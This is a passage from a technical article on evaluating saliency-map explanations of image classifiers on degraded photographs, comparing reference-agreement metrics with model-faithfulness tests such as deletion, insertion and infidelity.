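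Using a single reference for all these models ignores differences in how they make their predictions. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a principle called model relativism, under which a good evaluation should prefer different explanations for two models that make similar predictions by different means. A fixed reference violates this principle. If one retrained network recognises the blurred fish by its outline and another infers it from the man's posture, the clean map gives both networks the same ideal explanation, although it can be accurate for only one of them.

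Rawal and colleagues use two formulas that make similar predictions, $0.7X_1+0.3X_2$ and $0.5X_1+0.3X_2$, to show a related problem. Metrics that check only the order and signs of the features give any explanation the same score for both formulas, even though $X_1$ has 2.3 times the weight of $X_2$ in the first and 1.7 times in the second. A finer metric would detect this difference if each formula had its own reference, but not if the clean map were the reference for every model.

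A good defense of Debiased-CAM is that the clean map can serve as a design target. If many networks are equally accurate but explain their answers differently, developers have to choose one, and they may reasonably prefer one whose maps resemble the old network's. Users would then see familiar explanations after an update, possibly without losing accuracy. Developers would still need to check whether the network they trained meets that target.

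### What blur removes

A debiased map can be accurate only if the degraded photograph still contains something in the marked region for the network to use. For blur, it is possible to calculate roughly what survives. Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the contrast of a regular striped pattern by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

where λ is the distance from one stripe to the next. Take a photograph 1000 pixels wide at σ = 16. Scales that repeat every 20 pixels keep about three millionths of their contrast, far less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, so no classifier can recover them. Light and dark areas that alternate every 200 pixels, such as a large fish against its background, keep 88%. At σ = 32 they still keep 60%.

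Whether the clean map is still correct depends on what the clean classifier was using. If it used the body's overall shape, that evidence is still there and the map may remain correct. If it used the scales, a network that recognises the blurred fish must be using something else. This could be the outline, and then the map still marks the right place but for a different reason, a change that Grad-CAM cannot show. If the fish is small, blurring may leave nothing useful in its region. In a night scene, the evidence can disappear along with the thing itself, since no part of a photograph taken at midnight supports the label "sunny".

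The map loss still requires the network to mark the fish in such cases. People in photographs hold fish in predictable places, so a network could comply by finding the man and marking the area in front of his chest. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' second user study reasoned similarly, accepting a map for "French horn" because it marked the exact spot where someone would hold one. That is a sensible inference for a person, but if a network did the same, its evidence would come from the man while its map marked the fish as the source.

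Zhang and colleagues conclude that degraded images kept enough information for the network to recover the salient locations. This is a fair conclusion, because when a debiased map agrees closely with the clean one, something in the blurred photograph must have allowed the network to work out where the clean map was bright. But that information need not have been inside the bright area.

A researcher could test separately whether the marked regions contain usable evidence by cutting them out of the blurred photographs and training a new classifier on the cut-outs alone. If the classifier did no better than chance, the regions would probably contain little usable evidence, and a map that marked them would be suspect for any model. If it did better than chance, that would show that evidence was available, but not that the debiased network used it. The cut-outs would all have to be the same shape,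 because otherwise their outlines could reveal the label.

### Training on the score

Debiased-CAM trains a network to reduce the squared error between its map and the clean map, then scores the result with PCC, a closely related measure. A high PCC after this training shows that the training worked. On photographs the network never saw in training, it also shows that the network learned a general way of producing such maps rather than memorising them. But because the network was trained on such a similar measure, the score is much weaker evidence of what the network relies on.

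Suppose, for illustration, that among networks trained only on labels, 80% of those that use the fish have maps that agree well with the clean map, compared with 10% of those that use the background. A high agreement score is then eight times as likely from a network that uses the fish. If adding the map loss to training raises these figures to 98% and 90%, a high score is only about 1.1 times as likely from a network that uses the fish, so it barely helps to tell the two kinds of network apart.

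Whether real networks behave like this depends on how easily they can match a map without using the region it marks, which is very easy with some architectures. In the example with three cells, replacing the weights $(5,0,-2)$ with $(-2,0,5)$ keeps their average at 1, so the Grad-CAM map stays at (2, 4, 4). But the contributions to the score change from (10, 0, −8) to (−4, 0, 20), so the score now comes from the water. The map loss is the same for both sets of weights, so training on it does not favor either set.

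This loophole is narrower in networks that average each activation map before a single final layer. In these networks, the cells of the map before ReLU add up to the class score, apart from scaling and a constant, so the fish's cells can be bright only if part of the score comes from them. But late cells respond to large areas of the photograph, as the masked VGG showed, so a cell over the fish can carry information about the man next to it. Nobody can tell from the map alone whether a network has used the loophole.

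Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), cited by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, deliberately fine-tuned models with a loss function designed to make their Grad-CAM maps unreliable. Zhang and colleagues did not intend to mislead, and their use of an honest target makes deception less of a concern. Still, the 2019 work shows that training can change Grad-CAM's output in a chosen way, so a map that has been trained directly needs more independent support than one that has not.

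### What can be said for the debiased map

The best argument for Debiased-CAM is that it computes the map from the retrained network and does not copy the old map, as in the two-region example. Training can change the map only by changing the network, and some of those changes may well be the desired ones.

Prediction performance improved too. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the marked locations were highly relevant to the task, which is plausible, since forcing the network to attend to useless regions would probably have hurt its predictions. But the maps also pass on knowledge from a network that was given the sharp photographs, and this guidance during training might help even if the final network relied on other regions. A control experiment could separate these explanations by training a third network on the same blurred photographs, but with maps taken from other photographs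 of the same class. If performance rose just as much, the marked locations would not explain the improvement.

Much of the dispute also disappears once Zhang and colleagues' aim is clear. They describe biased maps as less faithful to the original scenes, and they want explanations that agree with what people already know about the objects in them. For that aim, the clean map is a sensible target as long as people accept it. Zhang and colleagues accept that the ordinary network's biased maps reflect its reasoning, so they attribute the deviation to spurious correlations the network learned with blurred pixels. On their account, then, the biased map of the Fish photograph correctly reflects the network's reliance on those correlations, and the remedy is to change what the network relies on.

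They also suggest training a network's maps away from sensitive features. For example, a classifier's map might highlight a woman's face for "nurse" when it ought to highlight a stethoscope. In the same passage, they warn that someone could misuse the method by retraining an unfair model's explanations so that it only appears fair. The two uses share a training procedure and could produce the same maps, but they differ in whether the face still affects the prediction.

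Rawal and colleagues tested this kind of deception on tabular data, using models that based their decisions on race or sex. They used an existing attack to make the models behave as before on realistic inputs but differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use to probe them. Both methods then ranked a harmless feature as the most important. Two standard tests that alter the inputs also did not rate the true explanation as better in 10 of 20 comparisons.

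Rawal and colleagues' own test, AXE, takes the feature that an explanation ranks highest and measures how well that feature alone predicts the model's answers across the real data, without altering any input. AXE scored the true explanation higher in all ten of its comparisons. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered three datasets in which one column determined the answer. A version for saliency maps would be harder to build, because the evidence in a photograph is rarely confined to a single feature.

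### The uses that survive

The clean map is still the right reference for measuring how much degradation changed one model's explanation, and it doesn't have to be correct for this use. A sudden drop in agreement at a blur level where predictions hold steady is also a useful warning that either the classifier has switched to other evidence or the explanation method has become unstable.

Developers can also use the clean classifier's map as a training target if someone has first checked that classifier for shortcuts by changing its inputs as well as looking at its maps. They should report the result as agreement with the clean classifier.

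A clean or debiased map can also help people find things in a poor photograph. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants recognised a blurred church only because the map highlighted its steeple. An interface that uses the map this way should present it as the likely position of the object. Presenting it as the reason for the prediction encourages misplaced trust, especially when users can't see enough to disagree. At strong blur, one participant admitted to "flying a bit blind" but accepted the system's suggestion anyway.

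Comparison with the clean model's map is invalid for two common purposes. Researchers cannot use it to rank explanation methods on blurred photographs, because a method that correctly showed a change in the classifier would rank below one that missed it. A high PCC also doesn't show that a retrained network uses the fish. To test that, a researcher has to alter the photograph and see whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted a source tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari.

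## Testing a map against the model it explains

We can test a map without a reference map by changing the region it marks and running the classifier again. Comparing maps with one another is a poor substitute because explanation methods often produce different maps for the same image and network. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, compared the maps that different methods gave for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average PCC between methods was 0.48 for ResNet50 and 0.22 for ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer CNN.

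### Deletion and insertion

Deletion starts with the whole photograph. The researcher ranks the pixels by their values in the map, replaces the highest few per cent with a filler such as black, and records the classifier's probability for the class that the map explains. The researcher then replaces the next few per cent, and repeats this until every pixel has been replaced. The score is the area under the curve of recorded probabilities. If the map marks the pixels the classifier relies on, the curve falls early and the area is small.

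Insertion instead starts with a blank or heavily blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve indicates a better map. Deletion and insertion therefore measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively, at many sizes of marked region.

Both tests give the right answer for the two-region classifier of the previous section, where the accurate map of the blurred photograph had a PCC of −1 with the clean map. The classifier's score there was 0.6 from the background, with 0.1 from the object in reserve:

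| Map of the blurred photograph | Region removed first | Score after 0, 1 and 2 removals | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The region that the model used | Background | 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| A copy of the clean map | Object | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

An area means little without the area for a random order of removal. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves, reports insertion areas of 0.932 and 0.925 for two CAM methods over 200 images. A random order scored nearly as high, at 0.902, because the leaf fills most of each picture and almost any small set of pixels contains some evidence. *AgroVisNet* concludes that the highlighted region is enough to support the decision. That may be true, but much of the rest of the leaf seems to be enough as well.

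Papers also use the word "deletion" for different procedures. *What Pixels Are Enough?* removes the least relevant pixels first, so a high area under the curve is good. It also includes only images that the classifier gets right, which would exclude many blurred photographs. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) plots accuracy instead of probability and stops when 45% of the pixels are gone.

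### Average drop and Fake-CAM

Average drop tests a map in one step. The researcher scales the map to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it so that unimportant pixels go dark, and gives the result to the classifier. If $y_i$ is the confidence for the full image $i$ and $o_i$ the confidence for the darkened one, the score over $N$ images is

$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;y_i-o_i)}{y_i}$$

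The confidence for the Fish photograph at σ = 16 is 0.390, so a fall to 0.195 would count as 50%. A rise counts as zero. A companion measure, average increase, is the percentage of images for which the confidence rises.

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues showed the weakness of both measures with a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM. It returns the same map for every image, with a 0 in the top left pixel and a 1 everywhere else. Multiplying an image by this map changes only that corner pixel, so the model's confidence hardly changes.

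| Method, on VGG16 | Average drop (low is good) | Average increase (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

Score-CAM weights each activation map by how much it raises the model's confidence when used as a mask. Fake-CAM gives nearly all pixels the same value, so their order is unrelated to the image. Yet over the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, it beat both Score-CAM and Grad-CAM on average drop and average increase. It scored poorly on deletion but better than Grad-CAM on insertion.

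Poppi and colleagues' remedy combines average drop with two other terms. Complexity is the total saliency in the map, as a percentage of the maximum. Coherency asks whether the map stays the same when the method explains the darkened image instead of the original. It is the PCC between these two maps, rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to a percentage:

$$\text{Coherency}=100\times\frac{1+r}{2}$$

Coherency figures therefore look higher than the correlations behind them. Grad-CAM's 69.20 on VGG16 corresponds to an average PCC of 0.38, and a pair of unrelated maps would score about 50. Coherency also cannot catch a method that ignores its input, so Fake-CAM scores 100. (The zero in the corner is useful here, because the PCC of a completely uniform map has no value.)

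Fake-CAM does badly only on complexity, because its map covers almost the whole image. The final score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of coherency, 100 minus complexity, and 100 minus average drop, so if any of these three values is near zero, ADCC is too. Fake-CAM scores 0.01 and Grad-CAM scores 53.52.

Nieradzik and colleagues object that an empty map has perfect complexity, that meaningless maps can have high coherency, and that a combination of flawed measures keeps their flaws. An empty map would still get a poor ADCC, because it would lose all the model's confidence and fail on average drop. But a fixed blob in the centre of every picture could do well on all three terms. With a coherency of 100, a complexity of 20 and an average drop of 30, it would have an ADCC of about 82, level with Score-CAM, the best real method on VGG16. The drop of 30 is a guess, but it is plausible because the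 photographs tend to be centred on their subjects.

### Infidelity

Infidelity treats the numbers in a map as predictions. Let $I$ be a change that the researcher subtracts from the image $x$. Multiplying each pixel's change by its value in the map $\phi$ and adding up the products gives the predicted fall in the score, $\phi^\top I$. The measure is the average squared difference between this prediction and the actual fall:

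$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

In the two-region model, removing the object leaves the score unchanged and removing the background lowers it by 0.5. The accurate map, (0, 1), predicts drops of 0 and 0.6, which gives an infidelity of 0.005. The copy of the clean map, (1, 0), predicts drops of 0.1 and 0, which gives 0.13. Lower is better, so the accurate map also scores better on infidelity.

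However, infidelity depends on the map's units. Doubling the accurate map to (0, 2) raises its infidelity to 0.245, worse than the false map's. A Grad-CAM map has no fixed unit, so the researcher should first multiply each map by the single number that minimises its infidelity. A related measure, faithfulness correlation, avoids this problem by using the PCC between the predicted and actual falls in the model's output when random groups of pixels change.

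Infidelity also depends on the choice of changes to the image. When computed from faint noise, it describes how the classifier responds to faint noise and may not show what would happen if the fish were removed.

### When the filler does the damage

Deleting part of a photograph means replacing it with something else. Nieradzik and colleagues point out that a black patch has sharp edges and that the network may respond to it as if it were a new object. If the probability then falls, the cause may be the patch itself rather than the loss of what it covered.

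Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters. Their classifier, a vision transformer, sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran deletion with four ways of removing a patch. Black and white meant intensities far outside the range of any test scan, while minimum intensity meant the darkest value in the same scan. Attention masking cuts the patch out of the transformer's attention calculation, so that nothing has to take its place. These are the average areas under the curve, with 95% intervals:

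| Way of removing patches | Random order | Grad-CAM order |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 (0.348–0.363) | 0.347 (0.338–0.356) |
| White | 0.409 (0.383–0.435) | 0.332 (0.314–0.350) |
| Minimum intensity | 0.476 (0.438–0.514) | 0.323 (0.304–0.342) |
| Attention masking | 0.512 (0.479–0.546) | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) |

Grad-CAM does far better than a random order with attention masking, but is barely distinguishable from one with black patches. Grad-CAM's area is almost the same in both cases, so nearly all the difference comes from a change in the random order's area. Black patches apparently ruin the prediction wherever they are placed, so even a good map can't do much better than a random order.

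Filling the gap with the image's minimum intensity separated Grad-CAM from random almost as well as attention masking did. This is encouraging for CNNs, which have no attention to mask.

Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of explanation methods depends strongly on how the patches are removed. The evidence for this is thin for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with attention weights. Their scores never differed by more than 0.010, and their intervals always overlapped. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in all four versions, but the proof in HiResCAM's favour covers only CNNs with a particular final layer, so this result doesn't contradict it. The study tested only one model, which had an accuracy of 0.57, on 116 scans. Faithfulness can be tested on a model with low accuracy, but other models may react differently to black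 patches.

Some researchers avoid fillers by changing the pixels only slightly. Nielsen and colleagues add a faint copy of the map to the image and measure the fall in accuracy. Plain gradients were the best explanation in their test. This result is nearly guaranteed, because a small step along the gradient changes a score more than any other step of the same length. Nieradzik and colleagues make a slight adversarial change to every pixel, then undo it in the order given by the map. SmoothGrad performed best of 16 methods. They compute the adversarial change from gradients, so their test may also favour gradient-based methods, though less directly.

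Another way to avoid fillers is to combine whole pictures. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arrange four photographs in a square, two of the class to be explained and two of other classes. They then measure what share of the map's positive saliency falls on the two of the class being explained. This assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class. To study blur, a researcher could blur all four photographs equally, so that only the borders between them would look out of place. The result would show how well the explanation method works on blurred images in general, but not what the classifier used in the Fish photograph.

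### Deletion on a degraded photograph

The test has to use the degraded photograph and the classifier that produced the map, which is the ordinary classifier for a biased map and the retrained one for a debiased map. Deleting pixels from the sharp original would test the map against a different prediction from the one it explains.

The usual fillers can fail here. Many researchers replace pixels with a blurred copy of the same image, as *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) does for photographs of hands. Two Gaussian blurs combine into one with

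$$\sigma=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

so a filler with an extra blur of σ = 5 takes the Fish photograph from σ = 16 to only 16.8. The fish would still be there after its "deletion". Black removes little from a night scene, and a neutral grey patch looks blue in a photograph with an orange tint. In any blurred photograph, a patch with hard edges is the sharpest thing in view.

A better filler has the same brightness, tint and sharpness as its surroundings. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses noise computed separately for each image, to stay close to what the classifier normally receives. *What Pixels Are Enough?* also uses a method called ROAD, which estimates the missing pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise. A researcher who made the degraded copy can instead paint over the region in the sharp original and then blur the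 result. This gives the patch soft edges and leaves none of the fish smeared across its surroundings. But it removes a little more than the marked pixels contained, so the fall in confidence may slightly overstate their importance.

The researcher should test each filler with a random removal order on the same degraded photographs. If the random curve drops immediately, as it did with black patches on the MRI scans, the researcher needs another filler. Removing single pixels at random also leaves a speckled picture, while following a Grad-CAM map removes whole blobs. Following the Grad-CAM map of an unrelated photograph is a fairer control because it removes blobs of a similar size.

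The low starting confidence causes a separate problem. At σ = 16 the curve starts at 0.390 instead of 1.000, so its area will be small even for a bad map. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which tests maps for a model that answers in text, rescales its scores between those for the original image and a blank one. Applied to the probability $p(t)$ after removing a share $t$ of the pixels, this gives

$$\tilde p(t)=\frac{p(t)-p_{\text{blank}}}{p(0)-p_{\text{blank}}}$$

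Suppose that a blank image gets a probability of 0.1 for "Fish", and that the deletion area is 0.40 for the sharp photograph and 0.25 for the blurred one. The map of the blurred photograph appears better on the raw areas. After rescaling, the areas are 0.33 and 0.52, so the blurred photograph's map is worse. Rescaling isn't needed when comparing two maps of the same photograph and classifier, because both curves start and end at the same values.

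Rescaling is unreliable when the starting probability is close to the blank one, as it may be for "Fish" at σ = 32. In that case, the researcher can use the class score before the softmax, or test the map for "Dog", the label the classifier gave.

### Whether the measures agree

Even with a good filler, these measures can produce different results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed methods that psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results before asking what it measures. The team trained one CNN on CIFAR-10 and scored four explanation methods on 10,000 images, along with an edge detector that doesn't use the network.

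Tomsett and colleagues used two measures. The first removes pixels in order and averages how far the model's confidence has fallen after each step. The second changes one pixel at a time and correlates the resulting drops in confidence with the map's values. For maps from the same method, the Spearman correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the method. They conclude that the measures do not capture the same underlying quantity.

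The order of removal even reversed the ranking of methods. SHAP and gradient times input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel values) did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but the edge detector was among the best when the least relevant were removed first and the confidence should stay high. An edge detector gives low values to large flat areas such as sky, and painting over these with another flat colour removes very little, so the score depended more on the pictures than on the network.

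Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. A method that scores best on average may therefore score worse than others on many individual images, and one deletion curve for the Fish photograph would be weak evidence about its map. Tomsett and colleagues stress that their results come from one model and show only what can happen.

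Shanklin and colleagues argue that some disagreement is legitimate. Their example has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different values to the features, and each counts as marking the two that it values most:

| Values assigned to the four features | Features marked | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
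|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure, and any two measures rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first explanation correctly predicts the effect of removing single features, but the two features it marks contribute almost nothing without the others.

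According to Shanklin and colleagues, every such measure results from three choices:

- Comparisons: which altered inputs the researcher tries. For an image, these may lack the marked region, contain nothing else, or lack random patches.
- Assessment: which response counts in the explanation's favour. It could be a large fall in the score, a score that holds up, or a fall of the predicted size.
- Aggregation: how the results become one number, usually by averaging, sometimes by correlation.

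They rebuild eight published measures from these choices. If a map highlights the fish, a researcher has to decide whether to test that the classifier needed the fish or that the fish alone was enough for the classification. The decision depends on what people will use the map for.

Their main example comes from lending, where US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, which is a sensible way to divide responsibility. But a notice with two reasons would then name the late payments and the recent applications, even though correcting either the short history or the heavy use would help the applicant most, by lowering the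 score by 4.

This argument explains why deletion and insertion may disagree. It is less helpful for fillers, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of filler is part of a measure's meaning or a source of error. The black patches in the MRI study seem better described as a source of error, since nobody wants to know how a classifier responds to impossible scans. The argument also doesn't make a measure reliable if its rankings change from image to image.

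### A proposal for a single score

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, propose a score called MSI that covers both claims at once. They divide the map at a threshold, commonly 0.5, into relevant and irrelevant pixels. Then they compute a base score:

$$\text{Base}=\tfrac12\Big[(\text{Show}_{\text{relevant}}-\text{Show}_{\text{irrelevant}})+(\text{AUC}_{\text{show}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{hide}})\Big]$$

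The first difference is the classifier's accuracy with only the relevant pixels minus its accuracy with only the irrelevant ones. The second is an insertion area minus a deletion area, both limited to the relevant pixels. MSI is the base score minus the share of the picture that counts as relevant.

The first difference handles duplicated evidence well. A map that marks only the fish's head can score well on insertion, but it loses points because the classifier still recognises the fish from the tail, which is among the irrelevant pixels. A map that marks both the head and the tail scores higher.

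The penalty for size is harder to justify. On handwritten digits with added noise, KPCA-CAM had a lower base score than Grad-CAM (0.316 against 0.509), but its MSI was higher (0.128 against 0.091) because it marked 19% of the picture, while Grad-CAM marked 42%. A smaller map is easier to read, but it isn't more faithful if the classifier used a large area, as it may well do on a blurred photograph where only broad shapes survive.

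There are other easy ways to raise MSI without improving the explanation. Squaring a map with values between 0 and 1 keeps its pixels in the same order but pushes many below the threshold, which changes the score. Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that gives the highest MSI, so the threshold depends on the results it is used to score. They also still blank out pixels, with the problems that causes.

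Singh and colleagues also trained their own explanation method, LAX, to produce maps that score well on MSI. It scored 0.582 on the digits, far above Grad-CAM, but this is weak evidence for either the method or the measure. LAX learns from the correct labels, so when the classifier is wrong, it may mark evidence for an answer that the classifier didn't give. On CIFAR-10, LAX did worse than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.581 against 0.384, where lower is better). They take this as a sign that the images contain several informative regions, but LAX could also have done worse because it missed some of the evidence.

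### Combining the two kinds of test

Reference agreement and model faithfulness can each be high or low, which gives four cases for the map of a degraded photograph:

| | High model faithfulness | Low model faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| High reference agreement | The classifier still relies on roughly the same region as the clean classifier. Use the map as an explanation, after checking the clean classifier for shortcuts. | The map looks right but misdescribes the classifier. Don't present it as the reason for the prediction. Check whether training on maps caused the problem, and try another explanation method. |
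| Low reference agreement | The classifier has changed its reasons, and the map reports this correctly. Keep the map. Find out whether the new evidence is acceptable, and retrain the classifier if it isn't. | The map matches neither the reference nor the classifier. Draw no conclusion about what the classifier used. Look for blank maps, noise or a bad setting, then try another method. |

Agreement is "high" when the score is well above the floors and close to the retraining baseline. A faithful map should score clearly better than both a random order and the map of an unrelated photograph, on deletion and on insertion. Single images give unreliable results, so it is safer to use a whole group of photographs in the table, such as all those at one blur level whose label has changed.

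Some maps pass only one of the two faithfulness tests. When a map does well on insertion but poorly on deletion, the classifier can often rely on evidence outside the marked region, such as the tail when the map marks only the head. The marked region is then sufficient for the classification but doesn't include everything that matters. Good deletion with poor insertion suggests that the region is necessary but works only together with the rest of the picture. Poor results on both tests can also come from the filler, so the researcher should repeat them with a different filler before concluding that the map is wrong.

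The lower left case is the easiest to mishandle, because a low PCC looks like a fault in the explanation. If removing the man lowers the ordinary classifier's confidence in "Fish" at σ = 16 but removing the fish does not, the map with a PCC of −0.314 accurately shows that the classifier relies on the man. Replacing it with a map that highlights the fish would hide the classifier's fault from the people who could correct it.

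The debiased map of the same photograph highlights the fish again, but the classifier may still rely on the man. To test this, the researcher can paint over the fish in one copy of the blurred photograph and an equally large area of the man in another, then run the retrained classifier on both. If only covering the fish lowers the confidence, the retraining has probably changed what the classifier relies on. If only covering the man lowers it, the retraining has changed the map, but the classifier still relies on the man.
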